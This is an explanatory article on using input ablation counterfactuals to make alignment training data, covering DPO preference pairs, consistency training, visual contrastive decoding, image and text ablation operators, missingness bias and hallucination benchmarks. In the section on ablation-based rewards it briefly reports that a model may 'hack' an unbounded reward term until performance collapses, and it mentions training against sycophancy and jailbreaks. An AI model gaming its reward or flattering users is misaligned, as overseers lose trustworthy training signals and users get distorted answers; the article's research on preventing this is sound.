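# Input Ablation Counterfactuals as a Tool for Building Alignment Training Data

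## Comparing a model's output with and without part of its input

An input ablation counterfactual compares two runs of the same AI model, one with its whole input and one with a chosen part removed or corrupted, such as an image, a document, a hint or a line of reasoning. The difference between the outputs is an estimate of what that part contributed. Researchers have long used such comparisons to explain and test models, and in recent years they have also used them to make training data. They do this mostly because a second run of the model is cheaper and faster than human annotation, and nobody has to judge the result. However, two runs can differ for reasons that have little to do with the behavior researchers want to train.

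### Tokens, images and a fork that is not there

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of a word. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula (softmax) turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The software draws a token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole response $y$ to an input $x$ is therefore a product,

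$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_t p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. Researchers usually work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. Anyone with access to these probabilities can also compute how probable a given response is under an input that never produced it, and most of the methods that use ablation for training depend on this.

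A vision-language model takes images as well as text. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder et al., 2026) describes the standard design, in which a vision encoder turns patches of the image into numerical features and a learned projection maps those features into the space where the language model represents text. The language model then works as before, so the formula above still holds, with the image as part of $x$.

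A user asks a model to describe a photo of a table laid for dinner, with plates, knives and glasses but no forks. The model outputs "each place has a plate, a knife and a fork". The fork is a hallucination, meaning a claim that the image does not support. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (Leng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines object hallucination as text that is semantically coherent but inconsistent with the objects in the image. This coherence makes the error hard to catch, since readers expect a fork on a laid table.

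A model's language prior is what it would output from the text and its training alone, without the image. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures this prior by removing the image and comparing the probability of the model's text-only guess with that of the correct word. In one example, the image shows a beach where women play soccer and men play volleyball. A model filling in the blank in a caption about what the women are playing may choose volleyball because the surrounding words favor it.

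According to *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), the 20 objects that most often appear alongside dining tables made up about 80 percent of the objects that models hallucinated in photos containing dining tables. Leng and colleagues then found that models hallucinated such objects more often when noise obscured the photo. *NoLan* (2026) compared the output probabilities of LLaVA, an early open vision-language model, with and without the image. The gap was less than half as large when the model hallucinated as when it did not.

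Even with stronger models, a correct answer about an image is weak evidence that the model used the image. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) tested leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on questions about images without attaching any image. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60 percent of the time. On six standard benchmarks, leading models kept 70 to 80 percent of their accuracy without the images. Guessing explains some of that accuracy, because several of the benchmarks are multiple choice. But the same group also fine-tuned a small text-only model on a chest X-ray question set, and on held-out questions it outperformed the leading models and beat radiologists by more than 10 percent on average.

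### The counterfactual pair

The full input $x$ and the ablated input $x'$ form a counterfactual pair. In the running example, $x$ is the photo with the request to describe it, and $x'$ is the same request with the photo blanked out.

In the study of cause and effect, a counterfactual is what would have happened had one thing been different. A doctor who gives a patient a drug can't observe the same patient at the same moment without it. Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, point out that this limit doesn't apply when the system under study is a model, because an experimenter can run the model under both conditions.

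The comparison is unusually clean, but its results still need careful interpretation. Sampling is random, so two runs on identical inputs can produce different text. Comparing the probabilities of one fixed response avoids this problem. Matching answers are also ambiguous. If the model reports a knife both with and without the photo, it may have guessed both times, or it may have used the photo in one run and guessed in the other. Ben-Levi and colleagues therefore treat agreement between the two runs as a proxy for ignoring the image. They set aside as ambiguous the cases where the model answers confidently without the image and then answers differently with it, because the change might reflect real use of the image or a different guess triggered by its mere presence.

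Ablation differs from replacement in how it changes the correct output. Replacing the photo with one that does show a fork makes it correct to mention the fork. After blanking the photo, the only correct response is to say that the table is not visible. Replacement keeps the input looking natural, but somebody has to decide what else should change with it. Feder and colleagues give the example of turning American text into British text, where "colors" plainly becomes "colours" but it is unclear whether "congress" should become "parliament". They also warn that rewriting can introduce new accidental patterns. Fang and colleagues question the use of images built to contradict the text, because studies that use them assume models can handle such contrived material, which nobody has verified. Ablation avoids the choice of a substitute, but a model may react to how the gap looks (a gray box, a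 patch of noise) as well as to the missing information.

### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

Many of the training methods build on direct preference optimization, or DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback. Its data consist of an input $x$ with two responses, a chosen one $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "win" and "lose"). For the dinner table, $y_w$ might be "each place has a plate and a knife" and $y_l$ the same sentence with the fork added. Training minimizes

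$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with adjustable weights $\theta$, assigns to response $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability under a frozen copy, normally the model before this training. The difference of their logarithms, $h(y)$, measures how much training has raised or lowered the response's probability. The constant $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from the frozen copy. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset.

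The two models start out identical, so $h$ is 0 for both responses and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.693. If training then doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to about 0.626 with $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting. Each update raises the chosen response's probability relative to the rejected one's, and gives more weight to pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

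The loss depends only on the difference between $h(y_w)$ and $h(y_l)$. It can fall while the chosen response becomes less probable, as long as the rejected one drops faster. *mDPO* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports that this often happened with image data. The loss also doesn't represent why $y_w$ is better. Human labelers supplied that judgment in the original scheme, while in the methods covered here all or much of it comes from the ablation.

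### Five uses of a pair

The most direct use of the answer to $x'$ is as a rejected response. If the dinner photo is blanked and the model describes it anyway, the description will probably include the fork. That description and an accurate one, both attached to the intact photo, form a response pair for DPO. Pi, Han and colleagues (2024) did this in *Strengthening Multimodal Large Language Model with Bootstrapped Preference Optimization* by adding noise to the image features and taking the accurate descriptions from existing datasets. For a picture of a bear, the probability of "bear" fell as they added noise, while "person" and "man" rose and eventually overtook it. Damaging the image brings out the errors that the language prior favors, which are the errors the rejected responses should contain.

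One can also hold the response fixed and vary the input. The accurate description with the intact photo is then the chosen combination, and the same description with the ablated photo is the rejected one. The *mDPO* paper mainly proposes training on such input pairs. Wang and colleagues had trained a small model with ordinary DPO on 10,000 preference examples, then repeated the training with every image deleted. The scores on a hallucination benchmark were about the same, so the images had contributed little to what the model learned from the response pairs. In an input pair, the text is identical on both sides, so only the image distinguishes the chosen combination from the rejected one.

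The pair can yield a number instead of an example. The quantity

$$s(y) = \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y \mid x')$$

is the drop in a response's log probability when the part goes missing. With invented figures, suppose the accurate description has a log probability of −6 with the photo and −10 without it, while the sentence with the fork sits at −7 either way. The scores are 4 and 0, and the second response owes nothing to the photo. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, apply the idea to text, deleting the sentences that a model cites and using the drop as part of a reward for good citations. In reinforcement learning, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, compare a response's probability under the intact image and under one with, for example, 60 percent of its patches masked, and add a term that favors a large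 gap. There is a catch in any such score. The gap also widens when the response becomes less probable under $x'$, with no gain at all under $x$. The same paper warns that a model may "hack" the unbounded term until performance collapses, and adds a penalty to prevent it.

In a fourth use, the model's answer to $x'$ becomes the training target for $x$. Suppose the user adds to the request, "I think there's a fork by each plate." The model describes the photo with that remark removed, correctly leaving out any fork, and training then teaches it to give the same description when the remark is present. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) introduced this method on GPT-3.5, and *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The method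 needs no rejected response. It also uses no correct answers from outside, so it cannot fix an answer that was already wrong without the remark. If the model reports a nonexistent fork unprompted, the training target will include that fork.

The remaining use, visual contrastive decoding, works while the model generates text and doesn't change its weights. It subtracts a fraction of each token's score under $x'$ from its score under $x$. This makes "fork" less likely, because "fork" scores well even without the photo.

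### Teaching dependence and teaching indifference

Removing part of the input can teach a model either to depend on that part or to ignore it, depending on how training uses the answer to $x'$. With the blanked photo, that answer is the mistake, and training away from it teaches the model to depend on the photo. With the deleted remark, the answer is the target, and training toward it teaches the model to ignore the remark. Feder and colleagues similarly distinguish tests of sensitivity, where a change to the input should change the answer, from tests of invariance, where it should not. Confusing the two, for example by using the blank-photo answer as the training target for the intact photo, would teach the model to ignore photos.

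Comparing the two outputs doesn't show whether the removed part should matter. A person has to decide that, and the decision is not always easy. A user's hunch about a sum is no evidence about the sum, but a remark about the table from someone who sat at it may be good evidence. When a user's suggestions should not matter, the model has to learn neither to follow them nor to avoid them. Chua and colleagues had the simulated user suggest answers at random, so some suggestions were correct. If every suggestion had been wrong, the model could have learned to avoid whatever the user proposed, and its answers would still have depended on the suggestions.

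A model can prefer the right response for reasons unrelated to the input, so whether its preference depends on the input needs a separate test. *Context Blindness in DPO* (Ko, Park and colleagues, 2026) measured how much more strongly a model prefers the accurate response over the hallucinated one when a helpful caption accompanies the image. After standard DPO, the caption made almost no difference. The image was present with and without the caption and may have made it partly redundant, so this result does not show that the models ignored the image. But models whose preference strengthened more with the caption hallucinated less, and adding a term that rewards this strengthening reduced hallucination further.

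### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that lets a model satisfy the training objective without learning the intended behavior. Chuang and colleagues found one in their work on citations. The citations that scored higher on their reward tended to be slightly longer than the ones they replaced, so a model trained to prefer them could learn to cite more text. To prevent this, they padded the shorter, rejected citations with randomly chosen nearby sentences, so that the model would have to learn which sentences to cite.

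The dinner table example allows the same kind of shortcut. If every rejected description mentions a fork and no chosen one does, the model can lower its loss by never writing "fork", even when a fork is in plain view. If every rejected photo is gray, it can learn to detect gray. So for each method, we need to ask what, besides the intended behavior, separates the chosen examples from the rejected ones, and whether the model could lower its loss by learning that instead.

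## Ways to remove part of an input, and what each leaves behind

Removing part of a photo means putting something else in its place, such as a gray square, a blur or a plausible filling. The replacement gives the model something new to respond to, and some replacements also keep part of the old information. The removal procedure, or operator, therefore affects what a counterfactual pair measures. If the edited input is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the data the model learned from, the model's answer may depend as much on accidents of training as on the missing information.

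### Operators for images

The most thorough option is to send no image, which leaves the model with only the text. Some models require an image, so *Seeing without Looking* (2026) used a black image of fixed size as its "no image" condition. This is not equivalent to sending no image, because the model can correctly report that the image is black.

One can also leave the photo alone and blank the features that the vision encoder computes from it. *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* (2026) compared four ways of doing this on LLaVA-1.5, within a method that reduces hallucination by contrasting the model's outputs with and without visual features. The method scored 3.55 on a hallucination benchmark (higher is better) with the features set to zero, and 3.48 with a learned placeholder. It scored 3.22 with shuffled features, which keep their values but lose their arrangement,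 and 3.15 with random noise of matching variance. The paper attributes the lower scores to partial information, which lets the model go on trying to use the image. That may be right for the shuffled features, but the noise replaced the features completely and so held no information about the photo. Perhaps the model treated the noise as some other picture.

Black or gray patches remove everything under them, but they leave the rest of the photo intact and add a visible outline. How much information they remove depends heavily on their arrangement. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2026) trained classifiers on bird photos with 90 percent of every image missing. The classifiers reached 62 percent accuracy when the missing pixels were scattered individually, but only 5 percent when they formed one solid rectangle. Scattered gaps remove little information because neighboring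 pixels resemble each other.

Pixel noise has a similar weakness. *Seeing without Looking* adds it using the formula $I' = (1-p)I + pN$, where $I$ is the image, $N$ the noise and $p$ the strength. The noise replaces the image completely at $p = 1$, but at $p = 0.5$ the whole image is still there, only fainter. Wang and colleagues, working on reinforcement learning, judged from examples that an image usually keeps its meaning even at high noise levels, and that masking patches removes that meaning more effectively.

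Blur removes fine detail but keeps the layout and large shapes, so whether it removes enough depends on the question. *VisualNeedle* (2026) tests models on small details in crowded scenes, which the models inspect by requesting enlarged crops. GPT-5.4 answered 31.22 percent of the questions correctly with intact crops, 11.33 percent with blurred crops, and 8.33 percent with all crops blacked out, so blur did nearly as much damage as black. In the dinner table example, blur may hide whether an object is a knife or a fork, but the model still sees a laid table, which makes a fork seem likely.

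Cropping removes everything outside the new frame and leaves an ordinary photograph. Image classifiers often train on random crops, so few other removal methods produce inputs closer to their training data. But cropping can't remove a knife from the middle of a table and keep the plates on both sides of it.

Generative infilling uses a second model to fill the gap with plausible content. In *How Do Inpainting Artifacts Propagate to Language?*, Yashwante, Abrahamyan and colleagues (2026) masked the center of photos, filled it in with versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, and compared captions before and after. In the captions, a man in a blue shirt became a woman in a blue shirt, and a blue and white plane became "a blue truck with a tail", though the filled-in pictures looked coherent. Infilling keeps the picture natural-looking but adds new content, and the model that receives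 the picture has no way to distinguish that content from the original.

Replacing the photo with a different one removes everything specific to the original and leaves a normal-looking input, but like infilling, it changes the correct answer. Parts of the old answer may still be true by chance. For example, if both photos show laid tables, both probably contain plates.

### Operators for text

Deleting words from a text shortens it and shifts the position of everything after the gap. Replacing each word with a mask token, a special symbol that stands for a missing word, keeps the positions. So does an attention mask, which leaves the text unchanged but stops the model from using the hidden words, as Hase and colleagues explain in the supplement to their 2021 study. A fourth method replaces the numbers that represent a word with zeros.

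The most elaborate operator averages over plausible replacements. A second language model proposes completions $\tilde{x}$ of the ablated text $x'$, the model under study answers each one, and the answers count in proportion to how plausible the completion is:

$$p(y \mid x') = \sum_{\tilde{x}} p(y \mid \tilde{x})\, p(\tilde{x} \mid x').$$

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, compared all five operators on BERT and RoBERTa, two small language models that they had trained to classify text. They removed 20, 50 or 80 percent of the tokens at random and measured accuracy. Every operator removed the same tokens, so any difference in accuracy should come mostly from how unlike the model's training data the resulting input was. Attention masks and mask tokens did best. Deletion fell up to 4.72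 points behind, and zeros up to 10.45. Averaging regularly trailed the best operator by more than 10 points and took by far the most computation. It probably did poorly because filling in the missing words of a movie review adds new opinions.

BERT was trained on masked text, so it tolerates mask tokens, as expected. Most current language models were trained only to predict the next token. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, tested one of these, Gemma-2b, on sentences from movie reviews. They counted an altered sentence as out-of-distribution if the model found it less probable than 99 percent of the unaltered ones. For the instruction-tuned version of Gemma, between 93 and 99 percent of the sentences with mask tokens were out-of-distribution. The figure was 63 to 81 percent with attention masks and 20 to 81 percent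 with deletion, depending on which words were removed. When another model rewrote the words, it was between 1 and 11 percent. However, that model's task was to reverse the review's verdict, so it replaced the original evidence with evidence for the opposite verdict.

For a version of Gemma fine-tuned on movie reviews, under 3 percent of the altered inputs were out-of-distribution with every operator. Alignment training usually starts from an instruction-tuned model, so the worse figures are more relevant. But those figures come from removing scattered words, which leaves broken sentences, while deleting a whole remark, such as the user's hunch about the forks, leaves an ordinary request.

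### Missingness bias

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) introduced the term "missingness bias" in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* for errors caused by how the removed region looks. They compared two classifiers of similar size on 10,000 photos from ImageNet, a standard collection with a thousand categories. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the picture and needs a value for every pixel, so the researchers painted patches black. ViT-S is a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each into a token. For this model, they dropped the tokens for the removed patches, and the later layers processed only the remaining tokens.

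When a quarter of each photo was removed, the ResNet's predictions were largely unrelated to the photo. When half was removed, they were concentrated in a few categories such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. A photo covered in black squares looks a little like a crossword. The ResNet also changed its answers quickly even when the least important patches were removed first, which should lose little information. The transformer's predictions stayed spread over the categories with half the photo gone, and it often kept its original answer with large parts of the photo missing.

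Filling the patches with the average color or with random colors misled the ResNet about as much as painting them black. Blurring them misled it less, but also removed less information, since the researchers could still roughly tell what fully blurred photos showed. The transformer did much better than the ResNet when patches were painted black, though worse than it did with dropped tokens.

That last result is not guaranteed to hold for every transformer. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes a transformer trained on brain scans that switched its prediction from "tumor" to "healthy" when patches away from the tumor were blacked out. Tokens also have to be dropped before the layers that mix information between patches, because after those layers the remaining tokens contain traces of the dropped ones.

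Both groups measure the bias as a shift in how often a model predicts each class $c$:

$$\text{bias} = \sum_c q(c) \log \frac{q(c)}{p(c)},$$

where $p(c)$ is the share of full inputs that the model assigns to the class and $q(c)$ the share of ablated ones. If a model calls half of the full scans healthy and 90 percent of the ablated ones, the bias is about 0.37. The measure has blind spots. It stays at zero if equally many answers switch in each direction, and it counts a shift as bias even where the ablation removed the tumors and "healthy" became the sensible answer. Hameed, Au-Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *BASED-XAI*, suggest a rough check for data in tables, which is to train a second model on shuffled labels so that it can only guess. If the real model does worse than that after an ablation, lost information is probably not the whole reason.

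Each remedy has a drawback. Natural fillings require a second model and add new content to the input. Dropping tokens requires access to the model's internals. Built-in support for missing values does not always help, and using it in XGBoost, a program that builds decision trees from tables, made the bias worse on two medical datasets. Retraining on ablated inputs works well but takes another training run.

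Sridhar and colleagues propose a method that takes much less compute than retraining. They leave the model frozen and correct its scores $z$ with a linear formula, $Wz + b$, fitted so that the corrected prediction for an ablated input matches the original prediction for the full one. On eight medical datasets of images, text and tables, this often matched or beat retraining, although retraining left less bias on the brain scans. The method needs access to the scores, and the size of $W$ grows with the square of the number of classes, so for a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens it would have ten billion entries.

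The correction would also shrink the difference that a counterfactual pair should measure, because its target is always the answer to the full input, even if the evidence for that answer has been removed.

### Retraining on ablated inputs

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) evaluates methods that rank pixels by their importance to a model. The usual test removed the top-ranked pixels and measured how far accuracy fell, but accuracy could also fall because the altered images looked unlike the ones the model was trained on. The paper's alternative, remove and retrain (ROAR), replaces the top-ranked pixels in both the training and test images with the average color, then trains a new model from scratch.

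A ResNet-50 scored 76.68 percent on intact ImageNet photos and 0.5 percent when a random 90 percent of the pixels were replaced. A model trained on photos altered this way scored 63.53 percent on them, so retraining recovered about 63 of the 76 points that the original model had lost.

The retrained model is a different model that could learn from pixels the first one ignored, so its accuracy shows what information the photos still contain, not what the first model used. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that unfamiliarity caused those 63 points of damage and missing information the other 13. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the difference but reply that if accuracy falls even after retraining, the missing pixels very likely did matter to the original model. Hase and colleagues object that asking what a model would have done had the ablated input been familiar is asking about another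 model with other training data.

Song and colleagues found a separate fault in the ROAR scores. Blurring the importance rankings improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons, even though a simple blur cannot add any knowledge about the model. Blurring turns scattered gaps in the input into solid ones, which destroy more information regardless of what the model relies on.

Hase and colleagues propose training the model under study on ablated inputs from the start. They give the example of a BERT model trained to classify single words. Masking the word always leaves the same input, a single mask token, which the model never saw in that training. Its output then depends on things like the random starting weights, and so does any explanation that uses that output. To prevent this, they add an ablated copy of every example to each training batch. Each copy keeps the original label and between 5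 and 50 percent of the words. This made the models up to 22.9 points more accurate on ablated text and nearly eliminated the differences between operators. Accuracy on full text fell by 0.7 points on average.

That tradeoff works well for explaining a classifier. For alignment data, keeping the original label is a problem because it rewards the model for giving the original answer when most of the evidence is gone. In the dinner table example, it would train the model to report plates and knives from a gray photo. Training on gray photos to make them familiar is still useful, but the target should be a statement that the table is not visible.

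### When the mask reveals what it hides

Suppose a classifier has to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of a photo, and somebody blacks out the object. The black patch now answers the question. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, use this example to introduce a general result. Write $I(A; B)$ for the information that $A$ and $B$ share, $C$ for the correct class and $M$ for the mask. Then

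$$I(x'; C) = I(C; x' \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid x').$$

The left side is everything the ablated image reveals about the class. The first term on the right is what the surviving pixels reveal, and the second is what the mask's shape and position reveal. The last term can cancel the second, but only if the mask is hard to make out in the image. With solid black patches, anyone can trace the mask exactly, so the last term is zero and nothing offsets the second. Rong and colleagues therefore estimate the missing pixels from their neighbors and add a little noise, which hides the edges. This also let them skip retraining and cut computation by up to 99 percent compared with ROAR. Song and colleagues found the same preference for solid gaps in this version.

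In text, too, a mask can reveal what it replaced. *RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) scores written explanations and tries to keep its scoring model from using words that merely restate the answer. Masking those words can fail because English usually forms a negation with a helping verb. In a past-tense story, "the ship did not sink" becomes "the ship [mask] sink", whereas a plain statement would have "sank". A mask followed by a verb form that doesn't fit the tense very likely replaced a negation. In pilot experiments, models could exploit this clue.

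Training on both masked and unmasked copies doesn't guarantee that a model will ignore a leaked answer either. Jiang and colleagues construct a small example in which a model performs equally well on both kinds of copy, as required, but still uses the leaked answer whenever it is present, because the mask distinguishes the two kinds. They instead have a language model rewrite the suspicious words so that the text reads naturally but points to a different answer.

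A fork-shaped gray patch over each fork also reveals what was removed, and a rectangle beside every plate reveals almost as much. Patches in random places, including places that never held a fork, reveal less.

### Choosing an operator

Most of this evidence comes from classifiers and research on explanations, where the model only has to answer an ablated input. In preference training or reinforcement learning, the model can also learn from the traces an ablation operator leaves, so the suggestions below are starting points.

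| Operator | Suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting text | Whole remarks, sentences or documents | Broken grammar when single words go |
| Mask tokens | Models that learned from masked text | Very unfamiliar to instruction-tuned models |
| Dropping image tokens | Vision transformers with accessible internals | Traces remain if the drop comes too late |
| Black or gray patches | Removing a known region completely | The outline is visible and may reveal the content |
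| Blur | Questions about small details | The general scene survives |
| Gaussian noise | Weakening an image by degrees | Meaning survives moderate noise |
| Cropping | Content near the edge of a photo | Cannot remove the middle alone |
| Generative infilling | Cases where somebody checks the filling | Adds content that changes the right answer |
| Swapping the image or text | Testing whether the answer depends on this particular input | Chance overlap with the original |
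| Averaging over replacements | Short gaps with few plausible fillings | Cost, and opinions in the fillings |

It helps to repeat a comparison with a second operator that fails in a different way. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) did this on twelve benchmarks, and gray masks produced the same broad pattern as blur. But agreement can depend on the task. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) corrupted the images given to Qwen3-VL-4B and measured how often restoring the model's internal states for the text brought back the right answer. For questions about where things are, the rates with noise, black images, and white images were within about a point of each other. For recognizing objects, the rate was 91.7 percent with black or white images and 81.9 percent with noise.

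## Visual contrastive decoding

Leng and colleagues introduced visual contrastive decoding (VCD) in 2023, and researchers still compare newer methods with it. VCD uses a counterfactual pair while the model generates text. It produces no training data by itself, but it adds the difference between two runs to the model's scores. Any fault in that difference therefore directly affects the output, and researchers have since measured those faults closely.

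### The procedure

The software first damages the photo by adding random (Gaussian) noise in hundreds of small steps:

$$v_t = \sqrt{1-\gamma}\; v_{t-1} + \sqrt{\gamma}\;\epsilon_t.$$

Here $v_0$ is the original photo, $\epsilon_t$ is fresh noise, and $\gamma$ sets how much noise each step adds. Each step also fades the photo slightly, so it gradually disappears. Leng and colleagues used 500 steps in most tests and 999 on POPE, a benchmark described below.

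The model then runs on both photos, with the same request and the same text so far. Every token $w$ gets a score $\ell(w)$ with the intact photo and a score $\ell'(w)$ with the noised one, and the software combines them:

$$\ell_{\text{CD}}(w) = (1+\alpha)\,\ell(w) - \alpha\,\ell'(w).$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. When it is 0, the model writes as usual. Leng and colleagues set it to 1. The software picks the next token from the new scores, appends it to the text in both runs and repeats. The second run makes generation much slower. In *ClearSight* (2025), Yin, Si and Wang timed LLaVA-1.5 at 0.141 seconds per science question without VCD and 0.293 seconds with it.

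Noise brings out the language prior, as it did with the picture of a bear in the first section. Leng and colleagues saw the same effect with a black banana, where more noise shifted the models toward "yellow" and "green". The noised run therefore gives a rough estimate of the language prior, which the formula subtracts to remove some of the prior.

However, the prior also contains grammar and common sense, and subtracting those can promote words that make no sense. To prevent this, VCD has a plausibility constraint. Before choosing, the software discards every token whose probability under the intact photo is less than a fraction $\beta$ of the most probable token's, so a token stays only if

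$$p(w \mid x) \ge \beta \, \max_{u} p(u \mid x).$$

With the usual $\beta = 0.1$, a token has to score within about 2.3 of the leader (the natural logarithm of 10).

### When the subtraction helps and when it hurts

Suppose the model has written "each place has a plate, a knife and a", and the next word is either "glass", which is correct, or "fork". The scores below are invented, and $\alpha$ is 1.

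| | Intact photo | Noised photo | Fall | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: "glass" | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Case 1: "fork" | 4.5 | 4.2 | 0.3 | 4.8 |
| Case 2: "glass" | 4.5 | 4.2 | 0.3 | 4.8 |
| Case 2: "fork" | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 5.5 |

In case 1, if "fork" and "glass" are the only two candidates, "fork" starts with a 62 percent chance. Its score comes mostly from the prior, so adding noise to the photo barely lowers it, while the score for "glass" depends on the photo. After the subtraction, "glass" has a 77 percent chance.

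In case 2, the model correctly gives "glass" the higher probability at first, 62 percent. This time the prior favors "glass", and the score of "fork" comes from the photo, perhaps because light on a knife blade looks like prongs. Noise hides the reflection, so the score of "fork" drops more than that of "glass". The larger drop counts as stronger support from the photo, so the subtraction raises "fork" to 67 percent.

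The constraint has no effect in either case because both words are plausible. It would matter for a word like "ladder" that scored 0.5 with the photo and −6 with the noise. The subtraction would raise its score to 7, above everything in the table, but the constraint would already have removed it because 0.5 is 4 below the top word's score.

Write $\Delta(w) = \ell(w) - \ell'(w)$ for the amount a token's score falls when the photo is damaged. The formula becomes $\ell_{\text{CD}}(w) = \ell(w) + \alpha\Delta(w)$, and the lead of a true token $g$ over a false token $h$ becomes

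$$\ell_{\text{CD}}(g) - \ell_{\text{CD}}(h) = \big[\ell(g) - \ell(h)\big] + \alpha\big[\Delta(g) - \Delta(h)\big].$$

A true token therefore gains on a false one only if damaging the image lowers the true token's score more than the false token's. The gain corrects an error only if it exceeds the false token's lead. In case 1, the gain is 1.7 and the false token's lead is 0.5, so the error is corrected. In case 2, the true token leads by 0.5, but the gain is −1.2, so the false token overtakes it.

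*MAD* (2026) states the assumption behind these methods: degrading the image greatly lowers the scores of words grounded in it but leaves the scores of hallucinated words about the same. The formula only requires the true word's score to fall further than the hallucinated word's. Whether either condition holds depends on the ablation and on why the model made the mistake.

### Variants and what they ablate

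M3ID removes the image altogether. Favero, Zancato and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding*, derive the subtraction from a simple model of forgetting. They assume that the ordinary scores are a blend of ideal scores $\ell^*$, which make full use of the image, and the scores without any image:

$$\ell = m_t\,\ell^* + (1-m_t)\,\ell', \qquad\text{so}\qquad \ell^* = \ell + \frac{1-m_t}{m_t}\,(\ell - \ell').$$

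This is the VCD formula with $\alpha = (1-m_t)/m_t$. On this view, the usual $\alpha = 1$ assumes that half of every score comes from the prior. M3ID instead sets the image's share to $m_t = e^{-\lambda t}$, which shrinks as the text grows. This gives $\alpha = e^{\lambda t} - 1$, which is zero at the start and increases with every token.

Favero and colleagues chose this schedule after comparing LLaVA's predictions with and without the image. As captions got longer, the two sets of predictions became more alike and hallucinated objects became more frequent. The researchers acknowledge that predictions can also agree for harmless reasons. For example, the text alone is enough to complete "peanut bu". M3ID therefore skips the correction whenever the model is confident about the next token.

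Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) disturbs the instruction and leaves the image intact. In one version, the second run includes a sentence telling the model that it is a "confused objects detector". The subtraction then removes whatever that sentence changed, which may have little to do with the image.

Two methods remove most of the image tokens inside the model, using attention to select them. Self-introspective decoding (SID) keeps the tokens that receive the least attention, for example 100 of LLaVA-1.5's 576, and drops the rest. Newer models don't have a fixed number of image tokens, so *CRoPS* (2026) keeps the bottom 25 percent when it runs SID on them. Attentional vision calibration (AvisC) instead keeps the tokens with unusually high attention, which it treats as "blind" tokens, and sets the rest to zero.

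The most recent variant removes the main objects. *Mask What Matters* (Chen, Liu and Qiu, 2026) uses a separate vision model, DINO, to find the most prominent regions of the photo, then paints over them in the photo's average color. By default, the mask covers 80 percent of the area. The mask doesn't depend on the question or on the model under correction, so that model's biased attention can't affect what gets hidden. But the mask may also leave the relevant object visible in a cluttered scene.

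### POPE and the shift toward "Yes"

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), which consists of 27,000 questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" about photos from COCO, A-OKVQA and GQA. The correct answer is "Yes" for half of them. The other half are about objects missing from the photo, chosen at three levels of difficulty. The random setting uses any missing object, the popular setting uses common ones, and the adversarial setting uses objects that often appear alongside what the photo does show, such as a fork when the photo shows a laid table without one.

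Leng and colleagues reported accuracy gains of up to 5.8 points. With LLaVA-1.5 on random COCO questions, accuracy rose from 83.3 to 87.7 percent. The model found 83 percent of the objects present, up from 73 percent, while the share of its "Yes" answers that were correct fell slightly, from 92.1 to 91.4 percent. They took the increase in objects found as a sign of better perception, but a model that answers "Yes" more often will also find more of them.

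Yin, Si and Wang (2025) argue in *The Mirage of Performance Gains* that this is most of what happened. They ran LLaVA-1.5 with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, and recorded how often it answered "Yes".

| | Ordinary decoding | VCD | Noised photo alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO random: accuracy | 87.1% | 88.6% | 76.7% |
| COCO random: share of "Yes" answers | 39.2% | 46.4% | 28.2% |
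| GQA adversarial: accuracy | 80.9% | 78.0% | 71.5% |
| GQA adversarial: share of "Yes" answers | 54.0% | 63.3% | 41.3% |

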